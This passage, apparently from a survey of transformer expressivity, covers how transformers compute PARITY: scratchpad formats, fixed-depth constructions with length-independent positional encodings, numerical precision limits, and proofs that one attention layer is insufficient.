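| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 |

After round t, the first t values are the correct running parities, so all n are correct after n rounds. If the network combines the bits in a tree instead, about log₂ n rounds are enough.

A looped layer can compute parity, but training may still fail to find the solution. Kim and Suzuki also trained their looped layer on the final answer alone, applying it m − 1 times, and it failed completely. The attention weights stayed almost uniform and the output stayed close to 0. Replacing the loop with several separate layers did not help. The network in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), which applies its layer once per bit, learned parity from final answers alone, so intermediate targets are not always necessary. The difference may come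 from the task as well as the network, because Kim and Suzuki's network has to find a hidden subset of the bits.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* compares scratchpads with two older designs that reuse layers. Universal Transformers share weights between layers and determine when to stop. The neural data router adds gates that let a symbol pass through a layer unchanged. On simple arithmetic, it handled up to three more operations than the training examples contained. The router needs at least as many layers as there are operations. A scratchpad has no such limit, because the network can write more steps.

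Loops and scratchpads do not contradict the limits on fixed-size transformers, because both give up constant depth. Hahn's lemma for soft attention, for example, has a constant that grows with every layer, so it gives a useful bound only if the number of layers does not depend on n. In a looped transformer, the number of layers grows with n. The same happens with a scratchpad, because each written symbol starts a new pass through the network. A four-layer transformer that writes 10,000 parities applies up to 40,000 layers one after another. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* points out that a transformer whose depth may grow polynomially with n can compute anything that an ordinary algorithm can compute in polynomial time.

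### Longer strings and the form of the steps, 2026

Transformers learn parity easily at a given length when they write out intermediate steps, but whether they can handle longer strings depends on how the steps are written. Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer causal transformers with about 25 million weights on strings of up to 30 bits and tested them on up to 60. Models that wrote standard running parities, with E for even and O for odd, failed on the longer strings, even though random shifts during training had adjusted the positional vectors for those lengths.

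A second format worked robustly up to 60 bits. The network starts with E and writes a new letter only when the parity changes, which is once for every 1 in the input. For 10110 it writes E O E O instead of O O E O O. Each step requires only two counts, the number k of 1s in the input and the number t of letters written so far, so the network never has to find a particular bit.

1. If t = 0, write E.
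2. If t is between 1 and k, write the opposite of the last letter.
3. If t = k + 1, stop and repeat the last letter as the answer.

These rules form a C-RASP program, although no C-RASP program can compute PARITY in a single pass. Zhou and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2023. They put a label before each bit, and their scratchpad listed only the labels of the 1s, interleaved with alternating plus and minus signs.

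| Approach | Trained on | Works up to |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues: pretrained model, prompting and fine-tuning | 8 flips | 20 |
| Zhou and colleagues: labels, 1s only | 30 bits | 50 |
| *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*: inductive scratchpad | 30 bits | 50 to 55 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues: matching words, pretrained model | 20 bits | 60, the longest tested |
| Kraus and colleagues: changes only | 30 bits | 60, the longest tested |

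The models, test sets and standards of success differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Kraus and colleagues report the best three training runs, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer strings. Their result therefore shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually does. No test uses strings longer than 60 bits. The format that writes only changes should become harder on much longer strings, because the network has to stop after exactly the right number of letters. With 1,000 ones it must distinguish 1,000 letters from 1,001, and for an averaging head that difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

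Kraus and colleagues also proved that a C-RASP program with periodic and local positional information can decide only languages in TC⁰ if it writes its steps in a fixed set of symbols, no matter how many steps it writes. The steps can depend on the input only through a few counts and the last few symbols, about log n bits in total. A TC⁰ circuit can compute those bits and look up the final answer in a table of polynomial size. Under the idealised training procedure of Huang and colleagues, a transformer therefore cannot reliably extend step-by-step solutions to tasks outside TC⁰. The limit does not affect PARITY, which is in TC⁰.

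The limit disappears if the number of symbols grows with the input. Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine if every position has its own label and the model writes its steps in the right format, again under an idealised training procedure. The labels play the same role as the matching words of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Kraus and colleagues note that a real model has a fixed context window, so half as many labels as the window has positions would be enough. They leave open how ordinary gradient descent can reliably reach such solutions.

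## Constructions with a length-independent positional encoding, 2025 to 2026

Scratchpads and repeated layers give a transformer more rounds of computation on longer strings. Three constructions from 2025 and 2026 instead use a fixed number of layers and a single pass. All three avoid the positional entry i/n, which changes with the length of the string and was the least realistic feature of the transformer that Chiang and Cholak built in 2022.

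That network needs i/n because it compares each position with the average, k/n. In January 2025 Kozachinskiy and Steifer found a head whose output depends mainly on 1/k, which the network can compare with 1/i.

### Three layers under full attention

The transformer has three layers with one head each and no layer normalisation. It accepts the strings with an even number of 1s, and its output at the first position is positive when it accepts.

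Layer 1 tells every position how long the string is, although the positional vectors do not depend on n. For any function f, let one entry of the positional vector be

P(1) = f(1), and P(i) = i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1) for i ≥ 2

The sum P(1) + … + P(n) telescopes to n·f(n), so a head that averages over the whole string returns f(n). If f is the natural logarithm, the first four values of P are 0, 1.386, 1.910 and 2.249. The first three average 1.099, which is ln 3, and all four average 1.386, which is ln 4. The values of P don't depend on the string's length, and one head can average several such entries at once.

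In layer 2, every 1 gets a score of 0 and every 0 gets a score of ln α − ln n, where α is a small constant (1/100 in the proof). After the exponential, a 1 has weight 1 and a 0 has weight α/n. All the 0s together therefore weigh at most α, however many there are. The head averages the bits with these weights and returns the share of the weight that falls on 1s:

r = k / (k + (n − k)α/n) = 1 / (1 + α/k − α/n)

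This is close to 1 − α/k + α/n. Every position knows n by now, so it can remove the last term and compare α/k with its own α/i. The feed-forward network at position i does this by computing

aᵢ = −|r − 1 + (α/i − α/n) − (α²/i² + α²/n²)|

The α² terms correct most of the error in the approximation of r. The remaining error at i = k is about 2α²/(kn), which is much smaller than the difference between α/i and α/k at every other position, so the score aᵢ is highest at position k.

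For the string 0110, n = 4 and k = 2. With α = 1/100, each 0 has weight 0.0025, so r = 2/2.005 = 0.9975.

| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score aᵢ | −0.0049 | −0.000025 | −0.0017 | −0.0025 |
| Value (−1)ⁱ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Position 2 wins, and its value is 1, for "even". But the scores are so close together that softmax would give all four positions almost equal weight. Layer 3 therefore multiplies them by a large number f(n), which layer 1 has also supplied, and outputs

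θ = (e^(f(n)a₁)·(−1)¹ + … + e^(f(n)aₙ)·(−1)ⁿ) / (e^(f(n)a₁) + … + e^(f(n)aₙ))

For the input 0110, θ is 0.001 with a multiplier of 1, 0.69 with 1,000 and 0.93 with 2,000. As f(n) grows, θ approaches (−1)ᵏ.

The remaining case is a string without 1s, where r is 0 and the scores peak at position 1, so θ is close to −1 although the number of 1s is even. Kozachinskiy and Steifer fix this by outputting the larger of θ and 1/(2n) − k/n, because the second number is positive only if k = 0. The network is then right on every string, but they do not discuss that its margin is only 1/(2n) on strings with no 1s or just one. With a single 1, for example, θ is close to −1, but the network outputs the second number, −1/(2n), because it is larger. Using ½ − r as the second number would avoid this, because r is 0 if k = 0 and at least 0.99 otherwise.

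### How large the multiplier has to be

The proof shows only that some f(n) is large enough, since there are finitely many strings of each length. Its inequalities do contain enough information for an estimate, however. They imply that the score at k exceeds the score at any other position i by at least

α|i − k| / (2ik)

The gap is smallest when i and k are neighbours near the end of the string, where it is about α/(2n²). Yang and colleagues quote a standard bound in their *Cookbook*, by which softmax weights differ from hard attention by at most 2n·e^(−gap) in total. Here the multiplied gap is f(n)·α/(2n²), so θ is within 1/3 of (−1)ᵏ if

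f(n) ≥ (2n²/α)·ln(6n)

This is of order n² log n, but order n² is enough because positions further from k have larger gaps. If f(n) = 600n² and α = 1/100, a position m places away from k has at most e^(−3m) times the weight of position k. All the other positions together therefore have at most 11 per cent of the weight of position k, and θ is within 0.21 of the right value at every length.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues criticise the 2025 construction for not bounding how fast its positional encoding grows. The positional entry that produces f(n) = 600n² is 600(3i² − 3i + 1), or about 1.8 billion at position 1,000. By this estimate, quadratic growth is enough.

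Rounding is a more practical difficulty. In a string of 1,000 bits, increasing the number of 1s from 500 to 501 changes r by 0.00000004. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart, so the two counts can round to the same r. A head that averaged the 0s instead of the 1s would return 1 − r, a small number that the same format stores much more precisely.

### Two layers with hard attention

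Like the 2022 construction, the three-layer transformer fails under causal attention because every position needs the total k. Kozachinskiy and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with a two-layer construction from October 2025 that works with causal attention. It has no positional encoding apart from a special symbol at the start of the string, but it relies on hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0.

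The October 2025 version of the *Cookbook* describes the parts of a parity transformer but not a finished one. The parts fit together roughly as follows. With the start symbol at position 0, a causal head with equal scores averages over i + 1 symbols at position i. The start symbol's share of that average is 1/(i + 1), and the other symbols together make up i/(i + 1). At the last position, the head also returns k/(n + 1).

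Layer normalisation then removes the denominators. For a number x, consider

LN(x, 1, −x, −1)

If ε = 0, multiplying all four entries by the same positive factor does not change the output of layer norm. The last position can therefore compute this vector for k from k/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1), and position j can compute it for j from j/(j + 1) and 1/(j + 1). Yang and colleagues call this vector a layer-norm hash. All these vectors have the same length, so the dot product of the vectors for k and j is largest when j = k. A hard-attention head in the next layer then reads only position k.

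In this construction, the positional encoding still has to indicate whether position k is odd or even, for example with an entry that alternates between 1 and −1. One possible way to avoid this requirement is to let position j store the vector for 2j instead. A head that searches for k then finds an exact match only if k is even.

Soft attention would need a large multiplier on the scores to replace the hard attention here. The score at the right position exceeds the score at the next one by only about 2/k⁴, which is 0.00000002 for 100 ones, so softmax would spread its weight almost evenly over the neighbours. The usual ε = 0.00001 would also cause errors, because it makes the vectors for larger j slightly longer. By a rough calculation, this moves the peak away from k once the string contains more than about 160 ones.

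Kozachinskiy and colleagues object that neither feature works with standard gradient training. Under hard attention, a small change to a score almost never changes which position is selected, so the gradient with respect to the scores is almost always zero. The *Cookbook* is more useful as a collection of methods. Yang and colleagues published it in a journal in 2026, with code and tests for each recipe.

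### Four layers, with soft and causal attention

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes both features. Its transformer has four layers, uses soft attention without layer normalisation, and works with full or causal attention. The entries of the positional vector for position i depend only on i and grow at most polynomially in i.

Only the attention at the last position matters. That position is numbered n, so its positional vector can supply any function of n without the averaging trick from 2025. The other positions contribute only their bit and their positional vector, which are the same under full and causal attention.

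The difficulty is the score. In the three-layer transformer, position i computes aᵢ itself, using r. Now the score has to be a dot product between a query that depends on k and n and a key that depends only on i. An absolute value such as |u − v| does not have this form, but a square does:

−(u − v)² = −u² + 2uv − v²

If u depends on the query and v on the key, −u² is the same for every position, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The remaining terms, 2uv − v², are the dot product of (2u, −1) and (v, v²). The *Cookbook* lists this among its methods for reading a chosen position.

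Squaring makes the gaps smaller, though. The values 1/i and 1/k can differ by as little as 1/n², which becomes 1/n⁴ when squared. The scores therefore need a multiplier that grows faster than n⁴, and the query has to contain the product of this multiplier and a number that depends on k. The feed-forward network cannot compute this product exactly, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues compute it in an attention head, using sums of powers.

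### Sums of powers

The construction is easiest to follow for strings with at least one 1 and not too many of them, where it needs three layers.

In the first of these, a head computes the same share r as in 2025, multiplied by 10. Call the result p:

p = 10r = 10 / (1 + α/k − α/n)

This number lies between 5 and 10. The next layer uses it as an exponent. Its scores are p·ln i, the product of p in the query and ln i in the key, so position i has weight iᵖ after the exponential. The values are i¹⁰, and the head returns

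G = (1ᵖ·1¹⁰ + 2ᵖ·2¹⁰ + … + nᵖ·n¹⁰) / (1ᵖ + 2ᵖ + … + nᵖ)

For large n, the sum 1ᵃ + … + nᵃ is close to n^(a+1)/(a + 1). The numerator is such a sum with a = p + 10 and the denominator one with a = p, so

G ≈ n¹⁰ · (p + 1)/(p + 11)

The head has multiplied a huge number that depends only on n by a fraction that depends on k. The approximation has to be very accurate, so the proof uses two further terms of the sum,

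1ᵃ + … + nᵃ = n^(a+1)/(a + 1) + nᵃ/2 + a·n^(a−1)/12 + a remainder of order n^(a−2)

and this replaces n¹⁰ by the more exact factor τ = n¹⁰(1 + 5/n − 5/(3n²)).

For small α, the fraction (p + 1)/(p + 11) is nearly 11/21 − C/k + C/n, with C = 100α/441. The last position knows n, so it can subtract the parts that do not depend on k:

H = G − τ(11/21 + C/n) ≈ −τC/k

In the third layer, the score of position i is

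Sᵢ = −2H·C/i − τC²/i²

This equals −τ(C/i − C/k)² plus a term that is the same for all positions, so it is highest at i = k. As in the 2025 construction, the value at position i is (−1)ⁱ, so the output is close to 1 if k is even and close to −1 if k is odd.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the score at k exceeds every other score by at least a constant times n⁶, which comes from multiplying the smallest possible squared difference, about 1/n⁴, by the multiplier n¹⁰.

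For example, with 1,000 bits, 500 ones and α = 0.1, G is about 5.26 × 10²⁹. Changing one more bit to a 1 raises G by about 9 × 10²², roughly one unit in the seventh significant digit. The score at position 500 is more than 10¹⁵ above the scores at positions 499 and 501, so after the exponential, the weights at 499 and 501 are exactly 0 in any ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Splitting the string

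The proof of the n⁶ gap assumes that 1 ≤ k ≤ cn for some small constant c. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this assumption by dividing the string into M interleaved parts, where M is an even number larger than 2/c. Part r keeps the bits whose positions leave remainder r when divided by M and sets the others to 0. It also gets an extra 1 at position r + 1, so every part contains at least one 1.

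With M = 2, the string 10110 becomes:

| Part | Bits kept | After adding the extra 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even positions) | 00010 | 10010 | 2 |
| 1 (odd positions) | 10100 | 11100 | 3 |

The M extra 1s do not change the parity, because M is even. The whole string has an odd number of 1s exactly when an odd number of its parts do. Here one part has an odd number of 1s, so the answer is odd, which is correct for 10110.

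The feed-forward network of the first layer makes the split, and the attention in that layer is not used. The next three layers process all the parts at once with M heads and produce M numbers, each close to 1 or −1. The last feed-forward network combines these numbers. It has one hidden unit for every pattern of M signs with an even number of minus signs, and a unit is active only when its pattern matches the signs of the M numbers. This works because the numbers stay close to 1 or −1. If they shrank like 1/n², as in the 2022 construction, a network with fixed weights could not tell the patterns apart by a fixed threshold.

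The size of the network depends on M, for which the paper gives no value. There are 2^(M−1) patterns, so the construction as written needs vectors with at least that many entries. The last step could use fewer units, because the sum of the M answers is close to M minus twice the number of odd parts, and a zigzag function of this sum needs only about M hidden units.

The split may be unnecessary for long strings. The small error in G adds an error to every score, and the proof bounds that error separately at position k and at each other position. If k is of order n, each of these errors can be of order n⁶, as large as the gap, so the proof requires k to be a small fraction of n. But the error in the score is proportional to 1/i, so it is nearly the same at neighbouring positions. The difference between neighbours is only of order n⁵, which is too small to move the peak once n is large enough.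 The example with 500 ones in 1,000 bits used no split. Strings without 1s are easy to detect, because p is then 0 instead of at least 5. By this estimate, three layers would be enough for all sufficiently long strings, and a fixed-size network can store the answers for the finitely many shorter ones. Kozachinskiy and colleagues claim only that four layers are enough.

### Why the answers can be confident

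In the new constructions, flipping one bit can change the output from nearly 1 to nearly −1 at any input length. Hahn's 1/n lemma does not apply to them because their positional vectors are unbounded, with entries that grow with position i like i² or i¹⁰.

In the three-layer transformer, the extra sensitivity comes from multiplying the scores by f. With 1,000 bits and 500 ones, changing another bit to a 1 changes r by only 0.00000004, which is well within the lemma's bound. But f(1,000) = 600 million, so after the multiplication the scores of neighbouring positions differ by about 24. Before the flip, position 501 has e^(−24) times the weight of position 500. Afterwards the reverse holds, so the flip has moved almost all the attention to the next position.

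The lemma implies that every soft-attention transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalisation needs unbounded positional vectors to keep a fixed margin on PARITY. It does not determine how fast they must grow, so it does not rule out growth much slower than i¹⁰.

### Numerical precision

Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that polynomial growth makes their encoding usable at practical lengths. i¹⁰ exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number only at about position 7,100, but precision becomes insufficient at earlier positions.

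If the network computes the score of position i term by term, as the paper writes it, the sum contains −2G·C/i and a term of almost the same size with the opposite sign. Near i = k, with k of order n, both terms are of order n⁹, while neighbouring scores differ by order n⁶. The arithmetic therefore needs a precision of about one part in n³. For 1,000 bits that is one part in a billion, or about 30 binary digits before counting constants, compared with 24 significant binary digits in a 32-bit floating-point number and 53 in a 64-bit one.

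Adding the two large terms before multiplying by 1/i, as in the definition of H above, lowers the required precision to about one part in n², but G must still be that accurate. In the example with 500 ones and α = 0.1, a relative error of about one in ten million, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, is enough to put the peak at the wrong position. The construction would work on 1,000-bit inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, but probably not in the 32-bit or 16-bit formats normally used for transformers.

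The output is just as sensitive to the weights. If the network passed G on with a weight of 1.0000002 instead of 1, the peak in the same example would move from position 500 to 501 and the answer would be wrong. In the 2022 construction, the weight would have to be about 1.002 to move the mark by one position. The 2025 and 2026 constructions thus use a more realistic positional encoding, but their solutions are harder for training to find. Neither Kozachinskiy and Steifer nor the 2026 team reports training experiments.

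### The constructions compared

The table lists the transformers that use the same weights at every length. The 2022 construction has two rows because layer normalisation with ε = 0 changes its margin. All the transformers listed have at least two layers, which is the minimum.

| Construction | Layers | Heads per layer | Vector size | Attention | Positional encoding | Layer normalisation | Works with causal attention | Smallest margin |
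|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | 2 | 2 | 9 | soft | i/n and cos iπ; depends on n | none | no | about 2/n² at best |
| The same, with an added layer | 3 | 2 | 18 | soft | the same | ε = 0 | no | constant |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025 | 3 | 1 | constant, not stated | soft | depends on i alone; order i² is enough | none | no | 1/(2n); constant with ½ − r |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | not stated | not stated | hard | start symbol only | ε = 0 | yes | constant if the head reads 1 or −1 |
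| Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | M | constant, at least 2^(M−1) | soft | depends on i alone; order i¹⁰ | none | yes | constant for long strings |

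## One layer is not enough, 2026

Every construction in the table above has at least two layers, and until 2026 nobody knew whether one layer was enough. Neither Hahn's 1/n lemma nor the circuit bounds can rule out a one-layer transformer that computes parity correctly on every string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no such transformer exists.

### Why splitting the string does not help

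Theorists already had two methods for proving that a task is too hard for one layer, and both divide the string between two parties. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky introduced the first in 2023, using communication complexity, the number of bits that two parties must exchange to compute a function when each knows only part of the input.

Suppose Alice knows the first half of a string and Bob the second. A head at the last position divides one sum over all positions by another, so Alice can send Bob the totals for her half, and he can add his own terms and finish the computation. If every number has about log n bits, a fixed-size layer can therefore compute only functions that need at most a small multiple of log n bits of communication. Checking whether the two halves are identical takes about n/2 bits, so one such layer cannot do it on long strings. PARITY needs only one bit, the parity of Alice's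 half, so this argument does not show that one layer cannot compute it.

The second method, from 2025, also works for networks with unlimited precision. It treats Alice's bits as the input and Bob's bits as settings that select a function of that input. One layer can produce only families of functions with limited variety, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family can label in every possible way. For PARITY, Bob's bits can select only two functions, the parity of Alice's half and its opposite. These can label one input either way but no two inputs independently, so the VC dimension is 1. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that both methods fail in the same way however the positions are divided. They used average sensitivity instead, which doesn't require dividing the string.

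### A fixed number of sign tests

In a one-layer transformer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. The proof treats the strings that end in 0 and those that end in 1 separately, so the query at the last position is constant in each case. The weight of any other position i, before the softmax divides by the total, then takes one value wᵢ(0) if its bit is 0 and another value wᵢ(1) if its bit is 1. That weight is therefore

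wᵢ(0) + (wᵢ(1) − wᵢ(0)) · xᵢ

which is a polynomial of degree 1 in the bits, whatever the scores are. The total weight Z is a sum of such terms, so it also has degree 1. The same reasoning applies to each entry of the weighted sum of values, N. Every number that a head outputs is thus a ratio N/Z of two degree-1 polynomials, and Z is always positive.

The feed-forward network then processes these ratios with the same units at every length. Suppose a head returns k/n and the network computes

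T = k/n − 2 max(0, k/n − ½) − ¼

This is positive when the share of 1s lies between a quarter and three quarters. The answer depends only on whether k exceeds n/4, whether it exceeds n/2 and whether it is below 3n/4. As k rises from 0 to 1,000 in a string of 1,000 bits, the answer changes twice, while PARITY changes 1,000 times.

For the general case, Kozachinskiy and colleagues write "the output is positive" as a logical formula about real numbers. The formula may contain addition, multiplication, comparisons, the words "and", "or" and "not", and statements that a number with some property exists. A ReLU unit u = max(0, v) becomes "either v ≥ 0 and u = v, or v < 0 and u = 0". By the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem, every such formula has an equivalent one without statements about existence. Finding it is called quantifier elimination. For example, "there is a number y with y² = v and y > 1" is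 equivalent to "v > 1". The resulting formula is a fixed combination of polynomial comparisons, and their number does not depend on n.

Multiplying by the positive totals removes the fractions. With two heads, the test N₁/Z₁ + N₂/Z₂ > 0 becomes N₁Z₂ + N₂Z₁ > 0, which has degree 2 in the bits. With H heads, a linear comparison of their outputs becomes a polynomial inequality of degree at most H.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the tests can also be counted directly. If it has m hidden units, m tests determine which are active. For each of the 2ᵐ patterns of active units, the output is a linear function of the ratios, so one more test determines its sign. Eight hidden units give at most 8 + 256 = 264 tests.

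The positional encoding affects only the coefficients of these polynomials. It may depend on n and grow arbitrarily fast, so the theorem also rules out a one-layer network with the i/n encoding from 2022. The model in the paper has no layer normalisation, but the same argument would cover it, because a formula can define a square root as a number with a given square. The argument does not directly cover feed-forward networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because GELU is defined using the normal distribution, which these formulas cannot express.

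### How often a polynomial can change sign

Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes the outcome of at least one test, so the answer's average sensitivity is at most the sum of the tests' average sensitivities. Each test is a *polynomial threshold function*, meaning that its outcome depends only on whether some polynomial in the bits is positive.

The strings of length n are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and flipping a bit moves along an edge. A degree-1 test cuts this cube with a flat surface. In three dimensions, a flat cut can separate the ends of at most 6 of the cube's 12 edges. O'Neil proved in 1971 that in n dimensions it can separate the ends of at most a constant times √n · 2ⁿ edges, whereas PARITY changes along all n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. An early version of the paper claimed the theorem only for transformers with one head, for which O'Neil's result is enough. With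 several heads, the tests have a higher degree and their boundaries are curved.

In 1994 Gotsman and Linial conjectured that no test of degree D is more sensitive than the best one that uses a polynomial in k alone. Such a polynomial can change sign at most D times as k runs from 0 to n. The changes affect the most strings when they occur at the most common values of k, those near n/2. Each change then contributes about as much as the single change in majority, which contributes √(2n/π), so for small D the total is about 0.8 D√n. Researchers later disproved the exact bound, but not its order of growth.

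Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, came close to a proof. For every polynomial threshold function of degree D on n > 1 bits,

average sensitivity ≤ √n · (log n)^(O(D log D)) · 2^(O(D² log D))

where O(…) stands for at most a constant times the expression in brackets. If D is fixed, this is √n times a power of log n.

The proof divides the positions into b blocks. Setting all bits outside one block at random leaves a polynomial in that block's bits. For all but about √b of the blocks, the polynomial's average is usually so large compared with its fluctuations that its sign almost never changes. With a million bits in 100 blocks, only about ten blocks matter, each with 10,000 bits. The largest possible average sensitivity on n bits is therefore about √b times the largest possible value on n/b bits. When Kane repeats this step on smaller and smaller blocks,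 the square roots multiply to √n, and the small losses at each step produce the other factors.

Since a one-layer transformer has a fixed number of tests of fixed degree, its average sensitivity is at most √n times a power of log n. PARITY has average sensitivity n, so the transformer must make mistakes once the strings are long enough. Any exponent below 1 would have been enough for this conclusion, and the weaker bounds that preceded Kane's already had one. Kane's exponent shows in addition how much sensitivity one layer can have, because majority reaches it. One head with equal scores can compute majority by returning k/n, from which the network subtracts ½ + 1/(4n). (The paper subtracts ½ + 1/(2n), which gives exactly 0 for 10110 and every other string of odd length in which the 1s win by one.)

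In October 2026 OpenAI removed the logarithmic factors by proving that the average sensitivity of a degree-D test is at most of order D√n, as Gotsman and Linial had conjectured. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the proof to an unreleased internal model. Shortly before, GPT-6 Pro had found a related bound, which Grebennikov verified and rewrote in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (2026). This bound applies to bounded ratios of two polynomials, and so directly to attention heads. If a head's values lie between −1 and 1, then for a fixed last bit each number it outputs has an average sensitivity of at most about 2.5√n, however large its scores are, whereas the constant in Hahn's lemma grows exponentially with the scores.

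These bounds also limit how often one layer can be right. Choose a random string and flip one random bit. If the transformer is wrong on a fraction δ of all strings, it is right on both strings with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, and its answer must then change. The probability of a change is the average sensitivity a divided by n, which gives

share of right answers ≤ ½ + a/(2n)

For a transformer with one head and eight hidden units, a is at most about 264 × 0.8√n, so the transformer must get some strings wrong at every length above about 45,000 bits. It is right on at most 61 per cent of strings at a million bits, and on at most 51 per cent at 100 million bits. The real limits are probably much lower, because 264 tests is a worst case. With 64 hidden units, the worst-case count exceeds 2⁶⁴, which is too large for the bound to rule out anything at any practical length.

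### Heads, degree and margin

Hsu found a more useful bound for a given length in May 2026 by replacing the ReLU network with a rational function, a ratio of two polynomials. If the layer has H heads, and the polynomials in the rational function have degree at most p, the layer can compute the parity of n bits only if

Hp ≥ n/4

For example, a one-layer transformer with twelve heads needs a rational function of degree at least 21 to compute the parity of 1,000 bits. The bound does not depend on vector size, so larger vectors do not help.

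In this proof the last bit varies along with the others, so products such as xₙxᵢ appear, and each head is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2. Adding H heads over a common denominator gives a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2H. Applying the rational function then gives an output P/Q, where P and Q have degree at most 2Hp. This output has the same sign as PQ, which has degree at most 4Hp.

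A polynomial of degree less than n cannot have the sign of parity. Consider the sum of its values on all 2ⁿ strings, with the sign reversed for strings that have an even number of 1s. Each term of the polynomial, such as x₁x₃, omits at least one bit. Strings that differ only in that bit give the term the same value but enter the sum with opposite signs, so they cancel and the sum is 0. If the polynomial were positive on the odd strings and never positive on the even ones, the sum would be greater than 0. Therefore 4Hp must be at least n. Paturi and Saks had published this limit for rational functions in 1994.

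ReLU networks are not rational functions, but rational functions can approximate them very closely at a modest degree. If the transformer has margin γ, an approximation with an error of at most γ/2 still gives the right sign on every string. Hsu combined this with an approximation theorem that Telgarsky proved in 2017. For a ReLU network with m units in each of ℓ layers,

H · m^ℓ · (ln(2ℓ/γ))^(2ℓ) ≥ n/C

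for some constant C, provided that the summed head outputs lie between −1 and 1 and each unit's weights are at most 1 in total. GPT-5.5 derived this part of the result from an earlier version of the note.

With a single hidden layer and a margin that shrinks like 1/n or 1/n², the product Hm must grow almost in proportion to n. A fixed-size network could satisfy the inequality only if its margin shrank about as fast as e^(−√n). The theorem of Kozachinskiy and colleagues rules out even that network because it holds for any margin, but the strings may have to be exponentially long in the number of hidden units. Hsu's inequality depends much less on m, so it is more informative about networks of realistic width that keep a reasonable margin.

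Both results concern a network that does not grow fast enough. If it may grow with n, one head is enough, and the growth can be slow if the network gets deeper. Suppose the string has 1,024 bits and the head returns y = k/1,024. Two ReLU units can compute

t(y) = 2 max(0, y) − 4 max(0, y − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as y goes from 0 to 1. Ten such layers in a row return exactly 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. With four bits, two layers are enough, and a string with three 1s gives 0.75, then 0.5, then 1. Ten layers of two units have m^ℓ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which equals the number of bits.

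### Attention without a feed-forward network

Rajaraman and colleagues removed the feed-forward network and found that parity then requires exactly one head per bit. In their model, a question mark follows the bits and supplies the query. The answer depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the heads' outputs.

Two bits are enough to show why fewer heads fail. With one head, the decision value is a ratio whose denominator is positive, so only the numerator F matters. It is a constant plus one term that depends on x₁ and another that depends on x₂. Adding up the terms gives

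F(00) + F(11) = F(01) + F(10)

because both sides contain each possible term once and the constant twice. If the head computed parity, with positive values for "even" and negative values for "odd", the left side would be positive and the right side negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions, so one head fails.

With H heads, clearing the denominators gives a sum of products, each with H factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. If there are more than H bits, every product does not depend on at least one bit, so the alternating sum is 0 for the same reason as in the proof for rational functions. The argument holds for vectors of any size and numbers of any precision.

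Two heads succeed on two bits. Their combined output can be

13 + 36/(k + 1) − 96/(k + 2)

which equals 1, −1 and 1 for k = 0, 1 and 2. Each fraction needs a head whose total weight is proportional to its denominator. In the first head, a 1 gets three times the weight of a 0, and the values are 49 for a 0 and 25 for a 1. In the second head, a 1 gets twice the weight of a 0, and the values are −48 and −24. The question mark has such a low score that its weight is negligible.

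| Strings | Number of 1s | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 49 | −48 | 1 |
| 01, 10 | 1 | (49 + 3 × 25)/4 = 31 | (−48 − 2 × 24)/3 = −32 | −1 |
| 11 | 2 | 25 | −24 | 1 |

The first head's output falls from 49 to 25, and the second head's rises from −48 to −24. The two curves have slightly different shapes, and their small sum changes sign twice. In the general construction, head j has a total weight of k + j, and the values are set so that the sum of n heads changes sign n times between k = 0 and k = n.

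The differences become very small as heads are added. With ten heads and ten bits, the formula that Rajaraman and colleagues use gives an output of 0.18 for a string without 1s and about −0.00000003 for a string with seven 1s.

The exact number of heads needed depends on whether a separate question mark supplies the query. If the last bit supplies it instead, one head can compute the parity of two bits. The head attends mostly to the first position, which has value 1, if the bits differ, and mostly to the second, which has value −1, if they agree, so its output is positive exactly when the bits differ. The same proof, with the last bit fixed, still shows that n bits need at least n − 1 heads here.

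Larger vectors cannot replace heads. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no function that H heads can compute needs vectors of at most 2H + 1 numbers. They also bound the precision it needs, though the bound is enormous. Parity needs relatively few heads, whereas almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n² or more. For any such function, 2ⁿ heads are enough.

### The minimum depth

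The lower bounds concern different models, mainly in what happens to the heads' outputs after attention:

| Result | After attention | Limit for PARITY | Holds at any margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | a ReLU network of fixed size | mistakes on all sufficiently long lengths | yes |
| Hsu, rational version | a rational function of degree p | Hp is at least n/4 | yes |
| Hsu, ReLU version | ℓ layers of m ReLU units | for fixed ℓ, H · m^ℓ grows almost like n | no, the margin may shrink only like a power of n |
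| Rajaraman and colleagues | a weighted sum | exactly n heads | yes |

Only the first result covers the complete one-layer transformer with the same weights at every length and no condition on the margin. Together with the two-layer constructions, it shows that the minimum depth for PARITY is two. The lower bound holds for both full and causal attention.

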